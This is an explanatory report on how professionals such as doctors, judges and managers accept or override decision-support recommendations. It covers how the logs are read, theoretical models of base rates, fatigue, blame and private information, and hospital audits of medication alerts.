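# How often professionals accept or override decision-support recommendations, and what that predicts about executives using AI

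## What acceptance and override rates measure

Decision-support software estimates a risk, proposes an action or warns of a possible mistake, and leaves the final decision to a person. Doctors encounter it when they prescribe drugs, judges when they set bail, and managers when they choose among job applicants. Many of these systems log each message and what the professional did next. Researchers use the logs to calculate how often people accept or override the software's recommendations, and published override rates range from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent. Company executives now receive recommendations written by AI systems, and these older logs offer one way to estimate how they will respond. How useful the logs are for this depends first on what the rates measure, which varies from one log to the next.

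### Scores, recommendations and alerts

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, without recommending an action. A judge might learn, for example, that a defendant has a "moderate" risk of missing court. A recommendation names a specific action, such as "release" or "do not prescribe". An alert warns of a problem with something a professional is doing or about to do, such as when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a known allergy and a warning opens on the screen.

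People often call both a score and a recommendation "the algorithm", but one can change without the other. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case of this in Kentucky. Before June 2011, the state's judges could see a prediction of each defendant's risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court. That month, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail, when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same. The policy added a choice about which risks are worth running, and a more cautious legislature could have limited the recommendation to low-risk defendants without changing any scores.

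Albright places decision systems on a spectrum. At one end, people decide without any algorithmic information, and at the other, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. Some systems in between provide only a prediction, while others add a recommendation. Acceptance has a clear meaning only when the software recommends something. A judge who sees a moderate risk score and sets money bail has not overridden the software unless a policy specifies what a moderate score should lead to.

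### Counting an acceptance

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations or alerts after which the professional did what the software proposed. The override rate is the share after which the professional did something else. The two add up to 100 per cent only if every response counts as one or the other, and a postponed or unanswered message may count as neither.

American courts use a related measure, the concurrence rate. *Measuring What Matters* (2011), a monograph for the agencies that supervise defendants before trial, defines it as the ratio of defendants whose supervision level or detention status corresponds with their assessed risk. Jurisdictions interpret "corresponds" differently. Meeting materials of the Nevada Courts allow the recommended and imposed conditions to differ in detail if the overall level of supervision is comparable. Indiana is stricter and compares the judge's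 order with the court's written protocol. *Indiana Pretrial Outcome and Performance Measures* (2022), from the Judicial Conference's Pretrial Committee, gives the example of a low-risk defendant whom the protocol would release without conditions. If the pretrial officer recommends release with supervision and the judge agrees, Indiana counts the judge as not concurring. A county that compared the order with the officer's advice, which Indiana treats as optional extra data, would count the same judge as concurring.

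### What a log records and what it misses

Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, list the fields they drew from the record system of a cancer centre in North Carolina. Each alert had an identifier, a name, the triggering event, the times of firing and response, the action that followed, a reason for any override, and any order the clinician signed. The log was fairly detailed but still needed careful reading. When staff responded to a reminder to ask patients about smoking, the action field held the same value, "acknowledge/override warning", whether they had finished the task or put it off, so the two could be distinguished only by the reason field.

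The same log shows that staff can respond to an alert without taking the recommended action. Staff clicked to confirm that they had done the smoking assessment in 55 per cent of the patient visits in which the reminder fired, but the results appeared in the patient's record in only 32 per cent. A second alert asked clinicians to discuss quitting and, where suitable, to refer the patient to a clinic. They responded without postponing in 87 per cent of visits, discussed treatment in 60 per cent and made a referral in 2 per cent. Any of these figures could be reported as "the acceptance rate". The referral figure is the easiest to misread, because clinicians identified only 12 per cent of the patients as ready to quit, so not making a referral was often sensible.

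Partial compliance can also inflate the acceptance count. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the order set it pointed to. A clinician who opened the order set and closed it without ordering anything would count as accepting.

A log that stops too early has a similar effect. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 drug alerts at a Seoul hospital. The log showed that doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. When the reviewers counted an alert as overridden if the doctor gave the patient the identical prescription within 48 hours, the number of overrides rose to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were reclassified as overrides. Both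 counts cover the same alerts, so the difference comes from the definition and the longer follow-up. Neither count describes the hospital as a whole, because the sample deliberately favoured drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

Logs often lack the reason for an override. Indiana makes that field optional, and the Seoul system collected no reasons. Without a reason, an override by a doctor with what economists call private information, meaning facts the software cannot see, looks the same as an override by a doctor in a hurry. Some overrides have nothing to do with the advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medications that fired when physicians opened the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. Physicians who dismissed it were waiting for the pharmacists.

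A response to an alert does not prove that anyone read it. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, timed physicians' responses to an alert about urinary catheters at a Singapore hospital. Physicians dismissed 13 per cent of all the alerts in under a second and 57 per cent in under two. The researchers thought it unlikely that physicians who responded in under a second had assessed the content. Passive alerts, which stay on the screen and require no click, leave the same record whether a clinician missed the message or considered and rejected it. In a usability test reported in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the passive version of an alert, and the testers had to point it out.

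More detailed logs help a little. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did immediately after opening 616 messages, and in 34 per cent of cases they went directly to the patient's record. Opening the record is reasonable evidence of attention, but not opening it is weaker evidence of inattention, since the doctor may already know the patient well enough.

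### Agreement and influence

The largest gap in any log is the decision the professional would have made without the software. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants and the judge releases 90 of them, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent. If the judge would have released 85 of those 90 without the tool, it changed about five decisions. A second judge releases only 60 of the 100, but would have released only 30 of them without the tool. The second judge accepts far fewer recommendations, yet the tool changed six times as many of that judge's decisions.

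If *A* is the share of cases in which people take the proposed action after a recommendation, and *B* is the share in which they would take it in the same cases without one, the recommendation's influence is *A* − *B*. Researchers can calculate *A* from logs, but they cannot observe *B* for the same cases, because a judge cannot decide a case both with and without the advice. They need a comparison group to estimate *B*.

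Researchers can create a comparison group by randomly giving advice to some participants and withholding it from others. They can also find one in a natural experiment, where a rule change or chance assignment determines who receives advice. Albright used the Kentucky policy in this way. In June 2011, defendants with low and moderate scores began receiving a lenient recommendation, and defendants with high scores did not. If bail decisions for the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, how much they diverged after that date measures the effect of the policy. The calculation does not use the share of judges who complied.

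An override can also hide a recommendation's influence. A judge who would have demanded $10,000 may see a recommendation against money bail and settle on $1,000, which is logged as an override. The same thing often happens with drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that "will monitor as recommended" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding drug-drug interaction warnings. Those doctors kept the prescription, so their decision counted as an override, but they said they would do what the warning advised.

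### Right and wrong responses

An override counts as appropriate if expert reviewers later judge that it was right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, physicians, pharmacists or nurses drew up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and published work, then checked the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart. These reviewers tended to agree with each other, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Park and colleagues had no stated reasons to work from, and their kappa was only 0.28 when they judged whether the doctor's response was right. Any figure for appropriate overrides is therefore only as certain as the reviewers' judgments, and reviewers cannot credit a doctor for a good reason that was never recorded in the chart.

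Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts as the alerts become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. Ancker and colleagues call the concept "poorly defined" and separate two mechanisms behind it. Under cognitive overload, clinicians receive more messages than they have time to sort, so cutting the useless ones should help. Under desensitisation, people stop responding to a message because they have seen it before, so a hospital would do better to retire old alerts or change their appearance. Under either mechanism, it is important to know an alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that when this share is low, overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then miss the true warnings.

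Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission errors and found that participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they worked without software.

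A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and a professional accepts everything, the log shows 100% acceptance, but the professional makes only one commission error per 100 recommendations. To detect the bias, researchers have to know when the software was wrong and look at what people did in those cases. Acceptance logs cannot reveal omission errors, because in those cases there was no message to accept.

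### The denominator

An acceptance or override rate depends on which recommendations are in the denominator, and this is easy to overlook. In a hypothetical court, a tool issues 1,000 recommendations in a year, 900 for release and 100 for detention. Judges override 10 per cent of the release recommendations (90) and 50 per cent of the detention recommendations (50). The overall override rate is 14 per cent (140 of 1,000).

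The next year the police arrest people for more serious offences, and the tool recommends release in 600 cases and detention in 400. Judges still override 10 per cent of the release recommendations (60) and half of the detention recommendations (200), so the overall override rate is 26 per cent. A newspaper could report that overrides had nearly doubled and that judges were losing faith in the tool, even though judges respond to each kind of recommendation as they did before. Comparisons between two courts, or between a hospital and a bank, can mislead in the same way if the mix of recommendations differs.

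The override rate depends just as much on the unit counted. The Singapore catheter alert returned each time a physician opened the patient's record until somebody acted on it, producing 66,049 alerts for 1,874 patients. If doctors dismissed the alert nine times for one patient and dealt with the catheter on the tenth, the override rate would be 90 per cent per alert but zero per patient. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, found that clinicians in a New York health system acted on only 14.65 per cent of about 2.8 million alerts. Spread over some 448,000 visits, that is more than nine actions for every ten visits.

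Counting per professional gives another answer. Suppose nine doctors receive ten alerts each and override half of them, while a tenth receives 910 and overrides 90 per cent. The override rate per alert is about 86 per cent, but the average doctor's rate is 54 per cent. The average doctor's rate is usually the better predictor of how a new user will behave, because the per-alert rate gives more weight to doctors who receive more alerts. Ancker and colleagues computed a separate acceptance rate for each clinician.

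### The default response

The default response is what happens if the professional gives the message no thought and takes the easiest step. When an alert appears after a doctor has ordered a drug, the easiest step is to click past it, which leaves the doctor's order in place. When a manager opens a plan prepared by a colleague or a piece of software, the easiest step is to click "approve", which leaves the preparer's choice in place. Clicking "approve" is a sign-off, a person's formal approval of a decision that someone or something else has prepared. The same inattentive person would leave a record of constant overrides in the first job and constant acceptance in the second.

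The catheter alert shows how design determines which response is easiest. Its makers did not want to obstruct the physicians' work, so they included a button that dismissed it. Any other response meant assessing the patient and then either ordering the catheter's removal or giving a reason to keep it. Busy people tend to choose the easiest response. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said they were more likely to click quickly through an alert when they were in the middle of urgent work such as writing admission orders. With a prepared plan, the easiest response is to approve it, and good prose may make approval easier still. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation, particularly from a large language model, makes readers put less effort into forming an alternative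 view.

Acceptances and overrides in a log therefore deserve different weight. Suppose a manager approves 95 plans out of 100. A manager who read nothing would have approved all 100, so the five refusals are good evidence that someone was reading, but we can't tell from the log how many of the 95 approvals were careful. With drug alerts, the acceptances are the better evidence of reading, because a doctor who read nothing would have accepted none.

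## What theory predicts about accepting and overriding

Suppose a hospital's doctors override 92 per cent of the alerts from one prescribing tool. Nearly all the alerts may be false, in which case the doctors are right to override them. The doctors may have stopped reading the alerts, or may ignore them because nobody will blame them for it. They may also know things about their patients that the software does not. Any of these explanations could account for the override rate, but each leads to different predictions about who overrides, when, and what would change the rate.

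### Base rates

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert depends on how common the hazard is as well as on how good the software is. Call the share of cases with a real hazard *h* (the base rate), the share of real hazards that the tool flags *s*, and the share of safe cases that it flags by mistake *f*. Then:

PPV = (*s* × *h*) / (*s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*))

PPV is the share of alerts that are true. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are hazardous, and the tool catches 90 per cent of hazards and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe orders. It raises 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so its PPV is 9/108, or about 8 per cent. A doctor who could always tell true alerts from false ones would accept 9 and override 99, an override rate of about 92 per cent. Training such doctors to override less often would make their decisions worse.

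Catching more hazards would barely lower the override rate. If the tool caught all 10, it would raise 109 alerts, and the perfect reader would still override 99 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe orders instead of 10 per cent, it would raise about 19 alerts, 9 of them real, and the perfect reader would override only about half.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low PPV because dangerous conditions are rare, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the teams that watch networks for intrusions, cites an extreme case. Only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts at one large operation were linked to a true attack, so an analyst there who dismissed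 every alert unread would be right about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Alerts are even less useful to skilled professionals. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* explains that operators' actions affect how often events that warrant a warning occur, so warnings are generally less informative for better operators. With the prescribing tool above, a doctor who wrote 50 hazardous orders in 1,000 would receive 45 true alerts and 95 false ones, and should override 68 per cent of all alerts. A doctor who wrote only 2 would receive about 2 true alerts and 100 false ones, and should override 98 per cent. A hospital that ranked these doctors by override rate might conclude that the better prescriber was more careless.

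These calculations assume a reader who can tell true alerts from false ones. Most readers have to act on a probability, and accepting an alert has a cost, since the doctor may have to change a drug that was working. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the standard rule for choosing between a safe action and a risky one. Let *c*₁ be the cost of playing safe when there was no danger, and *c*₂ the cost of taking the risk when there was. If the probability of danger is *p*, the safe action costs (1 − *p*) × *c*₁ on average and the risky one costs *p* × *c*₂. The safe action is better when:

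*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

The tool's PPV is about 8 per cent, so changing the order is worthwhile only if a missed hazard does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless change. A doctor who cannot tell which alerts are correct should accept all 108 if the ratio of these harms is above 11 and override them all if it is below.

A similar calculation shows when an alert is worth reading. If the doctor would otherwise click past it, and reading always reveals whether the hazard is real, reading is worthwhile when missing a hazard is more than 12 times as bad as spending the time to read the alert. For the security analyst with one true alert in 10,000, missing a hazard would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad.

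If base rates explain the overrides in a log, the override rate should be high from the first day and stay high until someone changes the tool or the mix of cases. Expert reviewers should also judge most of the overrides to be right. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) relies on this explanation when it compares a new system with existing drug alerts, because it assumes that published override rates of 49 to 96 per cent are close to the share of false alerts. That would be true only if doctors almost always judged alerts correctly. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. Base rates could account for nearly all the overrides at the top of that range, but at the bottom doctors overrode many alerts that the reviewers thought they should have followed.

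### Fatigue

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms, cognitive overload and desensitisation, which should produce different patterns in a log. Overload should lower acceptance of every kind of alert, including new ones, during visits with many alerts or a complicated patient, and acceptance should recover once the load drops. With desensitisation, acceptance of a particular alert should start high when the hospital launches it and decline with each exposure, even on quiet days.

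*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, calls the second mechanism "alert fatigue" and adds that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. This spread would help to distinguish the effect of fatigue from that of base rates. Adding worthless alerts about one drug should not change how a perfect reader treats good alerts about another, so if doctors start to ignore the good ones too, base rates can't be the whole explanation.

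Low acceptance of repeated alerts is harder to interpret because it fits all three explanations. Ancker and colleagues counted how often a clinician received the same alert for the same patient within a year, and used this as a sign of uninformative messages, which contribute to overload. Each repeat is also another exposure, and desensitisation requires repeated exposure. The repeat is probably also a false alarm, because the clinician may have settled the matter the first time, in which case even a perfect reader would override it.

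Under either mechanism, people who stop reading fall back on the default response, which is to dismiss an alert but approve a prepared plan. Suppose that professionals read 80 per cent of messages and agree with the software on 60 per cent of those they read. They would accept 48 per cent of alerts, because unread alerts are dismissed, and 68 per cent of prepared plans, because unread plans are approved.

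| Share of messages read | Alerts accepted | Alerts overridden | Prepared plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 18% | 82% | 88% |

When staff pay less attention, overrides rise in one system and approvals rise in the other. A manager who saw only the approvals might think staff had come to trust the software. The gap between the two acceptance rates equals the share of messages nobody read, which is 20 per cent in the first row and 70 per cent in the second. An organisation could estimate inattention by randomly assigning the same advice to one format or the other, provided the format did not change how much people read or what they decided after reading.

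Data from primary care clinics partly support the figures for alerts. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them, as overload predicts. They did not find the decline over time in acceptance of newly launched reminders that desensitisation would require. The rise in approvals of prepared plans is an inference, because Ancker and colleagues studied only alerts and reminders. It assumes that inattentive people approve plans the way inattentive doctors dismiss alerts. Approving a plan may also put the approver's name on it, which could lead some people to keep reading the plans.

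### Blame and reputation

A professional who reads everything may still follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Albright models a bail judge who cares about public criticism. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail and the defendant commits an offence, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe, but the judge still bears some cost for detaining someone. The judge compares two expected costs:

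- money bail: the probability that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to the judge of detaining someone
- no money bail: the probability of misconduct × the cost to the judge of the blame

Suppose detaining someone is a burden of 1 unit to the judge, being blamed for misconduct is a burden of 5 units, and half of the defendants with money bail stay in jail. Money bail is then an average burden of 0.5, so the judge waives it for defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 10 per cent. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong, and the burden of blame might fall to 2.5. The judge will then release anyone with a risk below 20 per cent. The recommendation changes the decision for everyone whose risk is between 10 and 20 per cent, even though the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant.

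The rival theory is that recommendations matter only because they convey information, so it predicts that they will not change the decisions of judges who already know the risk levels. Albright's results from Kentucky fit the blame model better. They do not prove that blame was the reason, since judges who deferred to the legislature's view would also have released more people.

Conversely, when the software recommends caution, ignoring it exposes the professional to more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who imagined being asked about a student the software had rated high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

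McLaughlin and Spiess generalise this idea, which they call recommendation-dependent preferences. They keep the costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and add a further cost when a mistake also goes against the advice. The extra cost is *d*₁ for playing safe after the software recommended the risk, and *d*₂ for taking the risk after it recommended safety. The decision-maker now plays safe when the probability of danger exceeds a threshold that depends on the recommendation:

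| Recommendation | Threshold for playing safe | Example with *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 4, *d*₁ = 1, *d*₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂) | 20% |
| Play safe | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₂) | 10% |
| Take the risk | (*c*₁ + *d*₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₁) | 33% |

The probability in this rule already includes what the decision-maker learned from the recommendation, so the change in threshold is a separate effect. McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible reasons for the extra costs. Deviating from the advice may trigger an audit or a backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure losses from the recommended action. Either way, acceptance rises and decisions get worse, because people follow advice that their own knowledge should have led them to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software withhold recommendations it is least certain about,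 so that the person decides those cases freely.

If professionals hesitate to override recommendations because they could be blamed, the effect should be large only where someone can trace a bad outcome to an override. Doctors override drug alerts at very high rates, which suggests that most of them do not expect that to happen to them.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to override. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes forecasts with the help of an algorithm, such as a treasurer forecasting a firm's cash flow. High-skill workers forecast better than the algorithm and low-skill workers forecast worse, but the manager doesn't know which workers are which, while the workers do. The firm would do best if low-skill workers always followed the algorithm and high-skill workers always used their own judgment. But an override would then prove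 skill, so low-skill workers would start overriding to look skilled. Weitzner shows that in any equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, low-skill workers override at least some of the time.

The losses can be large. Suppose high-skill workers are right 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm 80 per cent and low-skill workers 60 per cent, with equal numbers of each type of worker. Ideally, high-skill workers would use their own forecasts and low-skill workers would follow the algorithm, giving an average accuracy of 85 per cent. If low-skill workers always gave their own forecasts, the average would fall to 75 per cent, and the firm would do better with the algorithm alone. Overriding also increases as the algorithm gets less accurate, because a wrong override does the worker less harm and because skilled workers disagree with a poor algorithm more often, which makes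 disagreement a more convincing sign of skill.

Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations than to doctors who did not. The blame and reputation models both apply only when an observer can see the advice and the decision. Under the blame model, acceptance should rise if the observer mainly punishes mistakes made against the advice. Under the reputation model, it should fall if the observer mainly wonders what the professional adds to the advice.

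### Private information

Overriding improves decisions when the professional has relevant information that the software lacks, and gives it the right weight. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the judge has one number and the software has another, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose the software recommends detention whenever its number is above 0.5. On average, 75 per cent of the defendants it recommends detaining would offend. But a judge whose own number is 0.08 knows that the defendant will offend only if the software's number is at least 0.92, which is true of 16 per cent of those defendants. With the 20 per cent threshold from the table above, the judge should override, but with the 10 per cent threshold that fear of blame produces, the judge follows the advice and the private information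 does not change the decision.

Field studies have found both useful and harmful overrides. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews several of them. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm recommended box sizes without allowing for items that fold or compress, so warehouse workers could sometimes use a smaller box than recommended. Other workers switched to a larger box, and the researchers suspected they did so to save effort. A log would record both as overrides. At a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides raised profits on newer products, for which the software had little sales history, and lowered profits on products in decline.

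Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that following part of a plan can be worse than following all of it or none of it. An algorithm that plans several steps ahead chooses today's step assuming that people will take tomorrow's. If software recommends that a shop run down its stock because the plan includes a new order on Thursday, a manager who accepts the first recommendation and overrides the second ends up with empty shelves. In their model, even rare deviations can do great damage. They suggest that designers estimate how often people will follow the advice and choose recommendations that work at that rate.

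*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most evidence suggests letting people override algorithms generally does not improve outcomes. If so, professionals must often overrate their private information, and we would expect them to learn from their mistakes.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) explains why professionals may not learn whether a machine is better than they are. De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who uses a machine's help to decide whether to perform biopsies and is initially unsure whether the machine is better than a human. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right. If the doctor decides against one, they assume that nobody finds out and that the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

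Suppose, as before, that 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour, and the machine flags 9 of them along with 99 healthy people. A doctor who performs biopsies only on the flagged patients sees 9 successes and 99 false alarms, but never sees the 891 healthy patients whom the machine correctly left alone, or the tumour it missed. Even a good machine can look bad on this evidence, so the doctor's trust falls. Once trust has fallen far enough, the doctor relies on personal judgment again and performs biopsies on patients whom the machine would have left alone. When some of them turn out to be healthy, the doctor sees that the machine was right about them, and trust rises again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, this cycle never ends, and the doctor keeps overruling a better machine from time to time.

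The opposite error can occur when the condition is common, because most of the machine's flags are correct and a doctor who relies on them seldom discovers the cases it missed. The doctor may become permanently convinced that an inferior machine is better. Both results depend on the assumption that the doctor learns only from biopsies. A doctor who also kept track of how often the machine raised a flag would have more evidence for judging it.

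In this model, a doctor can keep overruling a good machine even without algorithm aversion, the researchers' term for prejudice against machines. In ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from the machine constantly rather than selectively. One way would be to check a random sample of the cases in which nobody acted.

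Researchers who study the logs face the same gap, which they call the selective labels problem. A court can observe whether released defendants offend, but not what detained defendants would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has information that the data do not record. If judges release only the high-risk defendants who make a good impression in court, the released group will offend less than the detained group would have, and a simple comparison will overstate the software's errors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes avoiding the problem by randomly assigning which cases come with an AI recommendation.

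### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Overrides of alerts | Approvals of prepared plans | What should change the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | High from the start, and mostly right | High if most plans are sound | Fewer false alerts, or better plans |
| Cognitive overload | Rise when many messages arrive together | Rise too (inferred) | A lighter load |
| Desensitisation | Low for a new alert, then rising | Rise with repetition (inferred) | Retiring or redesigning the message |
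| Blame | Fall where others can trace a bad outcome to an override | Rise under the same conditions | Audits, or withholding uncertain advice |
| Reputation | Rise where a manager uses them to judge skill | Fall under the same conditions | Hiding the advice from the manager |
| Private information | Concentrated in cases with facts the software lacks | Lower in those cases | Giving the software the missing facts |
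| Unseen outcomes | May never settle, even if the tool is good | May stay high for a poor tool | Checking cases in which nobody acted |

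## Hospital audits of medication alerts

Hospitals have logged doctors' responses to prescribing alerts since at least 2000, and no other field has as many override records. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and some systems also check age, kidney function or diagnosis. If the software finds a conflict, it shows an alert. The doctor can then cancel the order or go ahead with it, and doctors usually go ahead.

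### The average override rate

Two meta-analyses pool studies of interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint released before peer review, included 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8 per cent. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (*Health Informatics Journal*, 2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated a rate of 90 per cent.

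The two estimates are closer than they look, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals (73.0 to 86.7 and 85 to 95) overlap slightly. The choice of studies probably explains most of the remaining gap. The 2024 paper counted overrides by physicians, while the preprint covered clinicians in general and included more studies. Of the preprint's 44 studies, 25 reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. If those 25 were the 16 in the 2024 paper, averaging 90 per cent, plus nine others, and each study counted equally, the nine would need to average about 62 per cent to bring the overall figure down to 79.8.

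Neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital. The 2024 paper reports an I² of 100 per cent, meaning that practically all the variation between its studies comes from real differences in hospitals, software or methods. The confidence intervals describe only how precisely the researchers know the average. A hospital that installs interaction alerts next year could have a rate anywhere between the lowest and highest in the studies.

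A single hospital's override rate can vary just as much depending on which alerts are counted. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) reported that clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3 per cent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Poly and colleagues list the same study at 46.2 per cent, apparently because their figure also includes suggestions about age, kidney function and substitute drugs.

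### Four days in a teaching hospital system

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, audited one large teaching hospital system over four days in June 2013. "Meaningful Use" was a federal programme that paid American clinicians to adopt electronic records and required interaction alerts. The hospitals used a commercial alert product, and staff had already worked hard to customise it and reduce the number of alerts.

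Over the four days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts, or about one for every seven or eight orders. They overrode 2,280 (93 per cent) of the alerts. The rate was 95.1 per cent for interaction alerts and 90.9 per cent for allergy alerts. It did not differ significantly between senior physicians and trainees, or between the public and academic hospitals. Bryant and colleagues concluded that override rates were as high as researchers had reported more than a decade earlier.

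The average physician saw only 1.3 of these alerts a day and, at a 93 per cent override rate, would accept one every ten or eleven working days. That is hard to describe as an overload, and Bryant and colleagues wrote that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides. They also found no significant correlation between the number of alerts physicians received and their override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41).

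The correlation is weaker evidence than the low volume of alerts. The average physician received about five alerts over four days and accepted at most one, so individual override rates were very imprecise. The p-value is also odd, because an R² of 0.03 would be highly significant with 461 physicians. The researchers must have compared far fewer data points, perhaps groups of physicians who received the same number of alerts. The audit also counted only drug alerts, and physicians see many other kinds of message on their screens.

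A later audit found almost the same override rate and also recorded physicians' reasons. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (33 per cent), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1 per cent). Counting these as acceptances would lower the override rate to about 37 per cent. That would be generous, because a doctor can pick a reason from a menu just to close the alert. Poly and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed confirmed that physicians went on to monitor the patient.

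### Allergy alerts over ten years

The Bryant audit covers four days, so it cannot show whether doctors' responses change over time. Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, examined 611,192 allergy alerts from two large Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. The override rate rose from 83.3 per cent in the first year to 87.6 per cent in the last. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a steeper rise in a much smaller sample from another system, where clinicians overrode 72 of 105 allergy alerts in 2001 (68.6 per cent) and 341 of 420 in 2006 (81.2 per cent).

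Desensitisation could explain this rise, but so could a change in the mix of alerts. In Boston, doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of first-time alerts and 89.7 per cent of repeats. The share of repeats may have grown as patients' records got longer, but it would have had to grow by about 35 percentage points to explain the whole 4.3-point increase.

Opioid painkillers triggered nearly half the alerts, and their share had grown since the 1990s. Doctors overrode opioid alerts 88.7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than other alerts, so a ten-point increase in the opioid share would add about half a point to the overall override rate. These changes in the mix of alerts could explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

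The Boston data also contain good evidence that many doctors read the alerts. Percocet is a painkiller that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen. When a patient's record listed a Percocet allergy and doctors ordered those same two ingredients, they overrode 37 per cent of the alerts. When they instead ordered hydromorphone, a related opioid, they overrode more than 94 per cent. Doctors who clicked past every alert unread would have overridden both at the same rate. More generally, doctors overrode 74.6 per cent of alerts in which the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy, and 89.1 per cent of those in which the two drugs only belonged to the same group.

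Doctors overrode alerts only slightly more often when the reaction was not life-threatening (86.9 per cent) than when it could be (83.6 per cent). Even when the prescribed drug exactly matched the one recorded as causing a potentially life-threatening reaction, they overrode 74.1 per cent of 7,949 alerts.

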